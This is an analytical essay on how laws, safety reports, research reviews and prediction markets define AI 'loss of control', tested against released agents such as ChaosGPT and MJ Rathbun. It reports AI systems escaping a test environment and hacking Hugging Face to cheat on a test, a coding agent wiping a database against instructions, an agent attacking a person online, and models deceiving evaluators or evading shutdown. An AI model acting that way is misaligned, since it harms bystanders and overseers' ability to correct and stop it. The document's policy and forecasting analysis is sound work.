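California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, uses both ideas of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A model can cause such an incident by "evading the control" of its developer or user. It can also do so by acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if it carries out a cyberattack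 or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This second clause is close to a test of exercised control, because it would cover a model that its operator could have stopped but wasn't supervising. The attack on Scott Shambaugh wouldn't qualify, because an insulting blog post is none of those crimes and did far less harm than the definition requires.

The law separately deals with "critical safety incidents". According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, these include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, but that item gives no test for control. A proposed duty in an earlier draft came closer to one. According to an Assembly analysis of that draft, developers would have had to disclose whether they could still shut down "a model under their control" in a critical incident. The phrase suggests that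 a developer can have a model under its control without being able to shut it down, in which case "control" means something more like custody.

In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which covers an AI system that disobeys its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without permission, exceeds its intended scope, pursues goals its operators didn't intend, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The condition about harm seems to apply only to the last of these, so the definition would also cover an assistant that ignores an instruction about how to format a spreadsheet.

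A RAND report, which Stix and colleagues also quote, describes situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. It is unclear whether oversight can fail when nobody attempts it. If a night guard doesn't turn up, we would say the guard failed to protect the building, but we wouldn't say this if the building had never had a guard. Writers also disagree on how oversight relates to control. According to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), many don't distinguish the two, while Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024) implicitly treat control as direct human action and oversight as a broader supervisory role.

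The Institute for Security and Technology defines loss of control in terms of a specific party, the human operator. An AI system has to diverge from its "authorized constraints" so far that the operator is "no longer able" to prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or to return the system to an earlier safe state. The institute's *Q&A* (2026) says that reversibility separates warning level 3 from level 4. At level 3 people can still intervene and correct the system, and at level 4 that ability may start to break down.

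| Definition | Does it turn on ability or exercise? | Must recovery be impossible? | Does it cover deliberate release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Ability | No | Only if humans lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Safety Report, 2025 | Ability, but it also recognizes passive loss | Nearly: there must be "no clear path" back | Yes, if nobody can then regain control |
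| Safety Report, 2026 | Ability | Impossible or extremely costly | Yes, on the same condition, but the section leaves out passive loss |
| SB 53, unsupervised conduct | Exercise | No | Yes, if the conduct is a listed crime or cyberattack and does enough harm |
| SB 53, evading control | What the model does | No | Only if the model then evades its developer or user |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | What the AI does | No | Only if the agent departs from its instructions, rules or intended purpose, or is unpredictable and harmful |
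| RAND | Probably exercise | No | Unclear, and the consequences must be unintended |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The operator's ability | The operator must be unable to contain or reverse the outcome | Only if the agent breaks constraints that somebody set |

These differences affect which real agents count as out of control. ChaosGPT would hardly count under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, even though it was trying to destroy humanity, because it pursued the goals its operator had given it and did no known damage. MJ Rathbun probably would count, but only because its operator had told it not to be obnoxious. Under both the bill and the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, which refers to authorized constraints, an agent is oddly less likely to count as out of control if its operator gives it fewer rules.

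### Passive and active loss of control

The 2025 Safety Report distinguished two ways of losing control. In *active* loss, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. In *passive* loss, people hand important decisions to a system, which doesn't have to resist them. Those decisions may be too complex, opaque or fast for anyone to oversee properly, or people may stop overseeing the system because they trust it and nobody requires them to check. Competition can push companies and governments further in this direction.

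People who stop overseeing a system have abdicated, so the 2025 edition appears to count abdication as a loss of control. But it also defined control as an *ability* to oversee and halt a system, and people who stop overseeing it may keep that ability. These two positions are consistent if the ability declines with disuse. A benefits office that has let an AI decide claims for ten years may no longer employ anyone who could check the decisions, or who could do the work if it turned the AI off. Passive loss is then a gradual loss of ability that begins with abdication but takes longer to complete. This seems the better reading, because it explains why passive loss might be hard to reverse. It also means that an operator who stopped watching an agent yesterday hasn't lost control of it yet.

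The 2026 edition moves passive loss into a footnote and describes it as a society-wide problem, in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on AI too much for decisions and other important functions. Rathbun's case doesn't fit this description, because nobody depended on the agent and its operator eventually deleted it with no apparent difficulty. The operator didn't obviously trust it either, and may just not have cared much what it did. Passive loss is an accepted category, but it gives less support than its name suggests for counting a hobbyist's neglected agent as a loss of control.

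Active loss can be deliberate too. The 2026 edition suggests that someone might build or instruct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, or because they believe humans should have less control over AI. Others might become attached to an AI and want to remove its restrictions for ethical reasons. The 2025 edition described how one motivated person with a capable enough system might do it, by telling the system to resist interference and ignore any later requests. That person would be giving up the ability to stop the AI by having it resist, rather than by destroying a key as in other cases.

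An agent whose makers lock themselves out with hardware doesn't fit either category well, because it doesn't resist anyone and its makers haven't drifted into relying on it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats intention as a separate question from whether a loss is active or passive. Under that scheme, the loss of control over such an agent could be both intentional and passive.

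Usage is looser outside the formal definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's report calls loss of control a "hypothetical state", but in the *Q&A* its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says that in 2026 it is a gradual erosion of human oversight that is already happening. Most of the examples that follow in the *Q&A* involve active behavior rather than neglect, such as models deceiving evaluators or modifying code to avoid being shut down.

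### What two reviews count

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They looked for scenarios, meaning passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about an outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that could reasonably fall under at least one of four definitions: the EU Code's, the Safety Report's, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's, and that of the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. Only 12 of the 40 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Four of those 12 ended in human extinction, and the rest included engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and a major war.

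Stix and colleagues found that the EU Code and the Safety Report define loss of control differently, although both definitions came out of long efforts to reach consensus. In one case, a coding agent that had been told not to change anything wiped a company's production database. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU Code, because the user couldn't reliably direct the agent. It doesn't count under the Safety Report's 2025 wording, because regaining control was easy. Loss of control is therefore already happening under the Code's definition, but no AI now on the market is likely to have caused it under the Safety Report's. Stix and colleagues worry that calling minor events loss of control could make people skeptical of the more serious threat.

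Their solution is to grade events by *severity*, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviation" covers minor events that are easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible, such as extinction. They convert an event's estimated cost in dollars to a score out of 100:

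**score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)**

The top of the scale, $550 trillion, represents extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss is at about $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. That figure is a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The least costly of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, or a score of 71, so none of them counts as a deviation.

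This scale doesn't work well for released agents, because Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. They acknowledge that the two can differ, but think they are close enough for the scenarios they plotted. For an abandoned agent, they could easily be far apart. An agent that nobody could ever stop, but that did only $100 worth of damage, would score 14 out of 100 for persistence when it ought to score close to 100. The review also leaves out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because the outcomes are too uncertain, which excludes much of what people mean by passive loss.

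In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explicitly exclude passive loss. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole property and would generalize to real use. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, which newer systems have since surpassed.

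Uuk and colleagues borrow a classification from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under *explicit* control, an AI follows orders literally, and under *implicit* control, it interprets them with common sense. Under *intention-based* control, it works out what people probably want, and under *delegated* control, it acts without waiting for orders, based on its own view of what people would approve of. They define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, after which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They exclude delegated control because it raises different safety problems. Within active loss, they consider only unintentional cases in which the AI seeks power, since control is harder to recover when a system resists correction than when it is merely unpredictable.

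This is a decision about what to study, and they list the exclusion of passive and delegated loss among their limitations. In explaining Yampolskiy's view, they say that delegating decisions to AI *fully* would lead to a loss of control, because the system would no longer be following human commands or intentions. Their review therefore doesn't establish that abdication doesn't count. It does show that researchers who study whether AI can escape have a practical reason to set abdication aside, because they can learn little about whether people could steer an agent when nobody is trying to.

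### The case for counting abdication

The victims of an unsupervised agent have little reason to care how it came to be unsupervised. If an agent empties a stranger's bank account, the stranger loses the same money whether the agent evaded its operator's safeguards or the operator left it running without any. Either way, nobody corrects the agent, and it can do the same thing to someone else. SB 53 partly reflects this similarity by putting unsupervised crimes and evasion of control on the same list.

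Opponents can reply that two events may do the same damage and still be different kinds of event, because we prevent them differently. A phone call to the operator on vacation would stop an agent that was merely left unsteered, but not one that had escaped control. That is a good reply when somebody knows whom to call. For the first days after the attack on Shambaugh, nobody could publicly identify Rathbun's operator, so the operator's ability to stop the agent was no help to Shambaugh, who most wanted it stopped.

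Supporters can also point out that people often lose control of things they started on purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology opens its account of loss of control with a line from Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants objects and then can't stop them. The institute also quotes *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on national security, which lists an individual who "deliberately unleashes a powerful system" among the ways loss of control can occur.

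These examples show that people can lose control of something they started deliberately, but not that abdication alone counts as losing control. The apprentice tried to stop the magic and failed. If a farmer sets fire to the stubble in a field and goes home, most people would call the fire unattended while it stays in the field. If it spreads to a neighbor's woods and the farmer can no longer put it out, it is out of control, even though the farmer lit it on purpose. An agent that its operator ignores but could still shut down is more like the fire in the field.

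The argument from passive loss is harder to answer. If a government that approves an AI's decisions without reading them has passively lost control, it seems strange to say that an operator who doesn't even receive the decisions still has it. The best reply is that the government has come to depend on the AI and can't easily withdraw, whereas most operators can. That reply works for the 2026 edition's description of passive loss, which is about over-reliance, but less well for the 2025 edition's, in which people may stop overseeing a system just because they trust it.

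### The case against

The simplest objection to counting abdication as loss of control is that giving something away is different from losing it. Someone who donates a coat hasn't lost it, and an operator who turns off an agent's approval step hasn't lost control in the same way as one whose agent turns it off.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on the wording. The EU Code refers to humans "losing" an ability, and the Institute for Security and Technology to an operator who is "no longer able" to do something. Both describe a change, so it is at least natural to ask how it came about. But people also lose abilities through their own choices, as when someone stops practicing the violin and can no longer play it. The Safety Report describes a situation in which AI systems are outside anyone's control, regardless of how they got there. Supporters can add that an operator may give away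 something other people were relying on, as a lifeguard does by choosing to walk off the beach while people are swimming.

Another objection is that we already have better names for these cases. ChaosGPT was an attempt at misuse, and Rathbun looks like negligence. Many AI companies and researchers divide the risks this way. Chin and colleagues report that xAI's safety policy, for example, has two main categories, malicious use and loss of control. The labels matter because the remedies differ. Courts can make negligent operators pay and platforms can ban malicious ones, but neither remedy helps much with an AI that its developer is trying and failing to contain.

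But calling an event misuse or negligence doesn't settle whether it was also a loss of control, because misuse and negligence describe what a person did, while loss of control describes what happened to the agent. A texting driver can negligently lose control of a car. Negligence alone isn't a loss of control, though, since many drivers text and stay on the road. The car is out of control only if it stops responding to the driver or the driver can't respond in time.

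The most important practical objection to counting abdication as loss of control is that it would hide whether AI systems are escaping people who try to control them. Suppose investigators record 100 loss-of-control incidents in one year. In 95, nobody was supervising the agent, and in 5, the agent defeated someone's efforts to stop it. The next year they record 60 incidents, 40 of the first kind and 20 of the second. Someone who saw only the total would think the problem was getting better, because it fell by 40 percent, even though the number of agents that defeated efforts to stop them quadrupled.

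Supporters can answer that investigators should publish both numbers, because leaving out abdication would also hide how many agents run unsupervised. The Safety Report says a loss-of-control scenario needs an AI with enough capability, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Operators who release agents and stop supervising them provide that opportunity. If a capable agent starts resisting shutdown, it may well be one that nobody was watching.

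On balance, the objections justify keeping abdication separate from loss of control, under its own name, as long as somebody could still stop the agent. They are much weaker once an operator has destroyed that ability. If its maker deliberately built an agent that nobody could stop, it would plainly be outside everyone's control, even though it wouldn't show that AI can defeat human efforts to contain it. Calling this misuse would assign blame but omit the more urgent fact that nobody could turn the agent off.

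### Control that nobody had, or nobody should have

Both sides assume there was some control to lose or give away. Chin and colleagues mention an argument by Lee (2021) that we never had control of AI and so can't lose it. This argument has some force for released agents, whether or not it holds for AI in general. ChaosGPT's operator switched on continuous mode at the start, so nobody controlled that run before giving up control. An agent that starts under a dead person's will, with no custodian able to override it, has never had anyone who could stop it while it was running.

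Taken literally, any definition that requires a loss of control has a loophole. It covers an agent whose off switch breaks, because the operator is "no longer able" to stop it, but not an agent built without an off switch, because the operator never could. It would be perverse to count the second agent as safer. One way to close the loophole is to compare the maker's control after launch with its control before launch, when it could still have decided not to run the agent, and to say that the maker lost control by launching it. Another is to ask only whether the agent is out of control now, even if nobody ever controlled it.

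The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions the assumption that having control is good and losing it is bad. According to Chin and colleagues' summary of his 2022 paper, he argues that control can be direct or indirect and more or less robust, and that its value depends on what is being controlled. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not. Some forms of control over AI might therefore also be wrong. By contrast, Barrett and colleagues attribute to Gomez (2025) the view that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm in itself.

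If Nyholm is right, a person who releases an agent because they think it should be free might be acting on principle rather than neglecting a duty. That would change how we judge the person, but not whether the agent is under control. Nyholm's view does count against treating every loss of control as a harm. In a reply that Chin and colleagues also cite, Vacek (2023) holds that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. For agents that deal with strangers, Vacek's position seems more reasonable, even if one takes Nyholm's doubts seriously. Shambaugh, for example, had no say in whether Rathbun should be free to publish anything, but had to respond to what it published.

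## How forecasting questions resolve for released agents

The resolver of a forecasting question has to declare an answer by a set date, so people who write questions about AI have had to be more exact about what would count than legislatures, which can leave a definition vague and let the courts decide hard cases. Few of these questions depend on whether anyone steers an agent or could stop it. The answer more often depends on whether the agent can keep running without its operator, or on whose idea the harm was.

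Many of these questions are on Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money. The price of YES serves as the traders' estimate of the probability that the question will resolve YES, and the person who wrote a question usually resolves it.

### An agent that spreads to 50 devices

Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* asks whether an AI will spread like a computer virus before 2030. A market in Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* series uses the same criteria and resolves the same way. For a YES, credible sources must report that a system built on a language model or something similar has copied itself onto at least 50 devices. At least one of the copies must have made further copies, so 50 dormant copies sent from one machine wouldn't count. The agent must also have spread beyond a single owner, with at least 10 of the devices belonging to others.

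Under the fine print, the replication "must not rely on continued human control", so an agent doesn't count if, after its release, it needs an intentional signal from a human operator to continue replicating. The question can still resolve YES if a victim clicks on a link or the agent sends data back to the person who released it. The release can be accidental or intentional.

This tests the agent's dependence on its operator, specifically whether it would keep copying itself if the operator did nothing. An agent can pass or fail regardless of whether anyone is controlling it or could stop it.

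Suppose a programmer releases an agent that copies itself, and has a stop command that works on every copy but doesn't use it, even when the number of copies passes 50. On the capacity-to-stop definition, the agent is under control. The question should still resolve YES, because the criteria don't mention whether anyone could stop the agent. One could argue that the replication relies on human control, since it continues only because the programmer allows it, but the fine print describes a signal that the agent needs, and not using the stop command isn't a signal.

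Suppose the agent has no stop command but shuts itself down unless the programmer sends it a message every morning. This programmer can also stop the agent within a day, by not sending the message, but the question should resolve NO because the agent relies on a human signal to continue. So the question would resolve in opposite ways for two programmers who have much the same power over their agents. Truth Terminal's posting resembles the second design, since nothing appears unless Ayrey acts.

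The criteria are less clear about an operator who steers an agent that doesn't need steering. If the programmer picks the next target every morning, but the agent would otherwise have picked one itself, the replication doesn't rely on the programmer. But the fine print also requires the replication to be "autonomous", and a resolver could reasonably decide that an agent following daily directions isn't replicating autonomously.

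No agent discussed so far would have resolved the question YES. Spore.fun's original agent came closest, but it had only 13 descendants. With enough descendants, it would have counted despite the developers' kill switch. Manifold's traders gave YES an 82 percent chance in April 2025. In May 2026 they gave it 78 percent, according to the list of related markets under Manifold's *When will an AI develop, maintain and evolve by itself*.

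An older question, Manifold's *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware*, defines the relevant party differently. It requires that the AI spread "against user intent", and specifies that the user is the person whose hardware it reaches, not the person who was running it before. A virus that a malicious programmer designed and released on purpose therefore counts, but a controlled demonstration doesn't, because it wouldn't go against the intentions of anyone whose hardware was involved.

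### Whose idea it was

Another question in the *AI Warning Signs* series is whether an AI will scam somebody out of at least $500 before 2030. The question can still resolve YES if the operator deliberately releases the agent and tells it to make $1,000 "WHATEVER IT TAKES". But the operator can't explicitly tell it to scam people or break the law, because according to the fine print, "It must be the AI's idea." A scam that a human oversees doesn't count either. The market stood at 60 percent in July 2025.

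Under these rules, how a question resolves can depend on whether the operator was watching. If someone tells an agent to make money and never checks on it, and the agent swindles a pensioner out of $600, the question resolves YES, provided there is good evidence of the agent's intent. If the operator reads the agent's log during the scam and lets it continue, a human has arguably overseen the scam, and the question resolves NO. The replication question would resolve the same way whether or not the operator watched the agent spread to 50 devices.

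Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* is also meant to separate the AI's aims from people's. It resolves YES if a major AI "not trained to cause harm" causes or attempts significant harm and this becomes public. Its creator promised to interpret "attempts" liberally, because many models don't have much agency. Examples of such incidents include an assistant that installs hidden software to turn itself back on, and a chatbot that blackmails its users and can follow through.

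ChaosGPT nearly fits these words. On April 2, 2023, the question's creator added that "major" meant close to the state of the art, and listed GPT-3.5 among the models that qualified. The video of ChaosGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, appeared three days later. OpenAI hadn't trained the model to cause harm, and on a liberal reading the agent was attempting to cause it. But the criterion mentions only training, and ChaosGPT's destructive goals came from its instructions.

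A later part of the description suggests that ChaosGPT doesn't count. It excludes a case where a graduate student trains an AI to break out of toy test environments and the AI then breaks out of a real one, because the question is about "spontaneously developing harmful goals", and ChaosGPT's goals weren't spontaneous. The market was still open in July 2025, at 89 percent, so the market's creator hadn't counted ChaosGPT as resolving it. That seems right given the question's purpose, though someone who had read only its first sentence could fairly object.

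An incident in July 2026 is harder to classify. According to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), several models that OpenAI was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol, got out of their test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Nobody stole customer data. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok, although headlines called it rogue. The magazine described an agent that had pursued its assigned objective much further than the researchers intended.

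This description supports resolving the rogue-AI market NO, since the agent was working toward a goal that people had given it and was just better at hacking than they had expected. But nobody had asked it to attack another company, and it decided on its own to cheat. The case for YES looks stronger, because almost any harmful plan serves some assigned goal. If the market counted only harm done for its own sake, even its creator's examples might not qualify, since an assistant might turn itself back on just to finish its work.

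Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...* is a narrower question about whether the agents in the same incident took any of OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In September 2026, fourteen forecasters put this at 7 percent. The answer matters for capacity to stop, because a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer could keep running after OpenAI had turned off its own. People who disagree about whether the agents were rogue can still agree on what would make this question resolve YES.

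### A hundred million dollars in damage

Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* market asks whether such an incident will cause more than $100 million in damage in 2026. Traders gave it a 25 percent chance in May 2026. The description, which an AI wrote, counts a system as out of control if it does something its developers didn't intend, if it gets around the people overseeing it, or if it does harm while acting on its own. It also says that the market resolves NO if the system was operating as designed, even if harmful, or if the damage came from human misuse. The rules combine like this:

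**YES = more than $100 million in damage AND (unintended OR evades oversight OR autonomously harmful) AND NOT (as designed OR misuse)**

The autonomy test adds little once the exclusions are applied, although on its own it seems to cover any released agent that did enough damage, whether or not its operator could stop it. If the developers intended the agent's harmful behavior, it was presumably operating as designed, so the market resolves NO. If they didn't intend it, the incident already qualifies as unintended, whether or not the agent was autonomous. The test for evading oversight is redundant for the same reason, and an agent with no supervisor has no oversight to evade.

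An agent can behave as designed and still do something nobody intended, if its designer wrote bad instructions. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to push back and not to stand down. Suppose a similar agent followed those instructions and did $100 million in damage to a company that had rejected its code. The operator could say that nobody intended the attack, and a trader holding NO could reply that the agent did what its instructions encouraged. The word "developers" is also ambiguous. It could mean the company that trained the model, the programmers who built the agent software, or the operator who wrote the agent's personality file.

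One commenter found it hard to imagine a loss of control costing $100 million unless the AI was also autonomous enough to install itself permanently on unsecured servers. But an AI doesn't have to be unstoppable to do great damage. An agent with access to a large trading account could lose $100 million while its operator was at lunch, even if the operator could easily have stopped it. When another commenter asked about timing, the forecasting market's creator answered that any incident in 2026 counts, including one from before the market opened.

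Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* doesn't use the word "control", and it handles deliberate release much better. For it to resolve yes, people inside a company worth more than $10 billion must have activated the agent on purpose, without intending to damage the company. The agent must then cost the company more than $1 billion, bankrupt it or halve its market value. It doesn't matter how closely the agent was following its instructions. The question traded at 21 percent in April 2026.

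Supervision became part of this question in the comments, when a trader asked what would happen if Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, introduced a bug that cost a billion dollars. The creator responded by adding a rule that the damage counts if the agent puts the faulty code into use on its own, but not if a human approves it first. The rule tests whether a human exercised control, and a company can pass easily because an employee who approves everything without reading it counts as supervising the agent. If the same bug did the same damage at two companies, only the case at the company without an approval step would resolve the question YES.

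### Questions that need somebody to intervene

Some questions can resolve YES only if people act against the AI or the AI expects them to. Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown* covered the period to the end of 2024 and resolved NO on January 1, 2025. A YES required good evidence that an AI had taken concrete real-world steps to avoid being shut down, and that those steps had worked or plausibly could have. The creator allowed up to 10 percent doubt. For example, a consumer drone would have counted if it ran away because it had learned that its owner intended to shut it down.

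The AI also had to take the steps on its own, without being explicitly programmed or prompted to. ChaosGPT and Truth Terminal both ran during this period and produced text about not wanting to be stopped or deleted. Neither would have counted, because the question's creator ruled out systems that only plead with people or make notes about resisting. ChaosGPT would also have failed the autonomy requirement, because its operator had made immortality one of its goals.

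A NO resolution is little evidence about whether people could have stopped the agents that existed in 2024. If the drone's owner never wants to turn it off, it has no shutdown to evade. An agent that its maker built so that nobody could shut it down wouldn't count either, because the obstacle would be part of the design. The question is good for detecting AI systems that resist shutdown, as its creator intended, but an abandoned agent has no occasion to do so.

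A question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) has a similar feature. It asks whether, by 2050, AI developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own systems that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has shown "power-seeking" behavior. Such behaviors include taking control of a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet, acquiring a large amount of computing power, hacking, spreading itself, and getting around attempts to restrain it. The question is one of 75 based on interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, about which events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

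In 2023, eight superforecasters gave this an average probability of 38 percent, and five experts gave it 54 percent. Twelve people had put Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* at 70 percent by October 2024, and Manifold's question of the same name stood at 66 percent in May 2025. All these forecasts were made before the Hugging Face incident. Hacking is on the list, so whether that incident counts would depend on whether OpenAI tried to disable the models, and whether ending a test run is enough.

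For the question to resolve YES, the developers only have to try to disable the system. It resolves YES whether they stop the system by pressing a button or fail because it has escaped, so a YES doesn't show whether they were able to stop it. A developer who has abdicated may never notice the behavior and so never try to disable the system, in which case the question resolves NO.

The wording also lost its causal link between the interview and the final version. The expert originally described conflicts "that cause you to shut down" an AI, but the published criteria require only that the shutdown attempt come *after* the behavior. The titles on Manifold and Metaculus restore the link with "due to", though Manifold's criteria keep "after". If a company retired an old model to save money, ten years after the model opened a cryptocurrency wallet by itself, that would meet the criteria even though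 the wallet didn't cause the shutdown, as the title requires. Such a case would be a poor reason to revise an estimate of extinction risk, yet the superforecasters said that a YES would multiply their estimates of that risk by 2.4 on average.

### Risks that somebody ignored

Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* comes closest of these questions to a rule about abdication. The AI's actions must be "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators". Incidents where operators knew the risks and ignored them don't count, and neither do deaths from human decisions, such as those in a war, where AI is only a tool. The market adds together deaths from separate AI systems if they occur within 365 days. Its eight traders put a combined 36 percent on dates up to 2050 and 22 percent on never.

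This rule excludes much of what people fear from released agents. Auto-GPT's instructions described continuous mode as "potentially dangerous", so anyone who switched it on knew there was a risk. If a far more capable descendant of ChaosGPT killed a million people, the question would resolve NO because the operator had been reckless. As warnings about unsupervised agents spread, fewer operators can claim ignorance, so fewer disasters would qualify. A thorough enough safety campaign could therefore bring the probability of YES close to zero without preventing any deaths.

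The motive for the rule is reasonable, because a question about whether AI will surprise its makers has to exclude cases where the makers were warned. But whether an agent counts as "rogue" then depends as much on what its operator knew as on the agent itself, and a resolver would have to find that out.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote a question about the same number of deaths with a different rule. A panel of experts must conclude that the deaths weren't intended by any humans with "at least nominal control" over the AI's relevant decisions, if such humans exist. An operator who has abdicated but still holds the accounts has nominal control. The deaths can still count if this operator was careless, as long as they didn't intend them. The rule also covers an agent with no operator.

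Suppose a company releases an agent despite an internal memo warning that it could kill a great many people, and it does. This wouldn't count on Manifold, but it would meet the institute's conditions about deaths and intentions. The institute's question also requires experts to judge, within two years, that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10 percent. The superforecasters gave a disaster meeting all the institute's conditions a 6 percent chance by 2050, while Manifold's figure is 36 percent. The two figures estimate different things, and the extra condition explains some of the gap between them. The superforecasters were also an unusually skeptical group.

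### Five agents and three readings

All these question writers made some effort to say what they meant. If a question asks whether any AI agent will operate "outside human control" during a given year without defining the phrase, the resolver could take it to mean that nobody steers the agent, that its operator can't stop it, or that nobody can stop it. Under each reading, the answers for the agents described earlier would be as follows.

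| Agent | Nobody steers it | Its operator cannot stop it | Nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | YES, as far as anyone has reported | NO | NO |
| MJ Rathbun, during its attack on Shambaugh | YES, if the operator's account is true | NO | NO |
| Truth Terminal, in its posts on X | NO | NO | NO |
| A sealed agent such as TEE_HEE | YES, while the seal lasts | NO, because its makers can unplug the machine | NO |
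| An ownerless agent | YES | YES | NO, while a host or model supplier can cut it off |

The row for a sealed agent depends on who has the machine. If TEE_HEE's makers had put it on a rented server and destroyed their login, they could not have stopped it, and the answer in the middle column would be YES. The answer in the last column would stay the same, because the hosting company could still have switched off the server.

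The last row is hypothetical, since nobody has documented an ownerless agent. Under the reading that requires an operator who can't stop the agent, the sensible answer is still YES, because that reading is about whether the person responsible for the agent can halt it, and here there is no such person. A resolver might object that an agent without an operator can't have an operator who is unable to stop it, but that is too literal. The last column would change only if the agent had spread to so many machines that their owners couldn't remove it.

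A question about whether *any* agent is out of control needs only one example to resolve YES. If control means steering, one neglected hobby project would be enough in any year. If control means the operator's ability to stop the agent, the only YES in the table is for an agent that may not exist yet. If it means anyone's ability to stop the agent, the table has no YES. If the question doesn't define control, a forecaster can be well informed about every agent in the table and still be unable to say whether a YES resolution is nearly certain or very unlikely.

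### What an undefined word costs a forecaster

Here is an invented example. A forecaster thinks there is a 0.98 chance that some agent will run next year with nobody steering it. The figure isn't quite 1, because the resolver might not find convincing evidence that nobody was. The forecaster also gives a 0.30 chance that an agent's operator will be unable to stop it, and a 0.05 chance that nobody at all will be able to stop some agent. The question doesn't define control, and the resolver is equally likely to adopt each of the three readings. The forecast should then be the average:

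**(0.98 + 0.30 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.44**

A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where YES is 1 and NO is 0:

**Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²**

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Some versions add the same amount for the NO side, which doubles every score. Squaring makes large errors add much more to the score than small ones.

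Suppose a second forecaster agrees with all three estimates but assumes that "outside human control" means nobody can stop the agent, and so enters 0.05. The resolver decides that the phrase means nobody is steering the agent, finds a neglected agent and declares YES. The second forecaster scores (0.05 − 1)² ≈ 0.90, close to the worst possible score, while the forecaster who entered 0.44 scores about 0.31. They had the same opinion of AI, and their scores differ only because the second forecaster was wrongly confident about a definition.

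More than 60 percent of the expected penalty for a forecast of 0.44 comes from not knowing what the question means, and better knowledge of AI wouldn't reduce that part. If the true chance of a YES is *q*, the best forecast is *q*, which has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*). At 0.44 that is about 0.25, no better than always saying 0.5. A forecaster who knew in advance which reading the resolver would use would enter 0.98, 0.30 or 0.05. The expected scores would be about 0.02, 0.21 and 0.05, for an average of 0.09 instead of 0.25. The second forecaster, who always enters 0.05, can expect to score 0.40.

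The three readings needn't be equally likely, and much depends on who resolves the question. *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander's column about prediction markets on Astral Codex Ten, describes two systems. At Kalshi, a staff member decides. Kalshi's rules for a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars relied on the figure published by a major news source. The New York Times printed a low preliminary number without saying it was preliminary, then a higher one the next day, and Kalshi stuck with the first. At Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency vote on disputed answers, and those on the losing side forfeit some of it to the winners, so each voter has a reason to choose the answer they expect the others to choose. This usually favors the truth, because the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on, but it helps less when the dispute is about what a word means.

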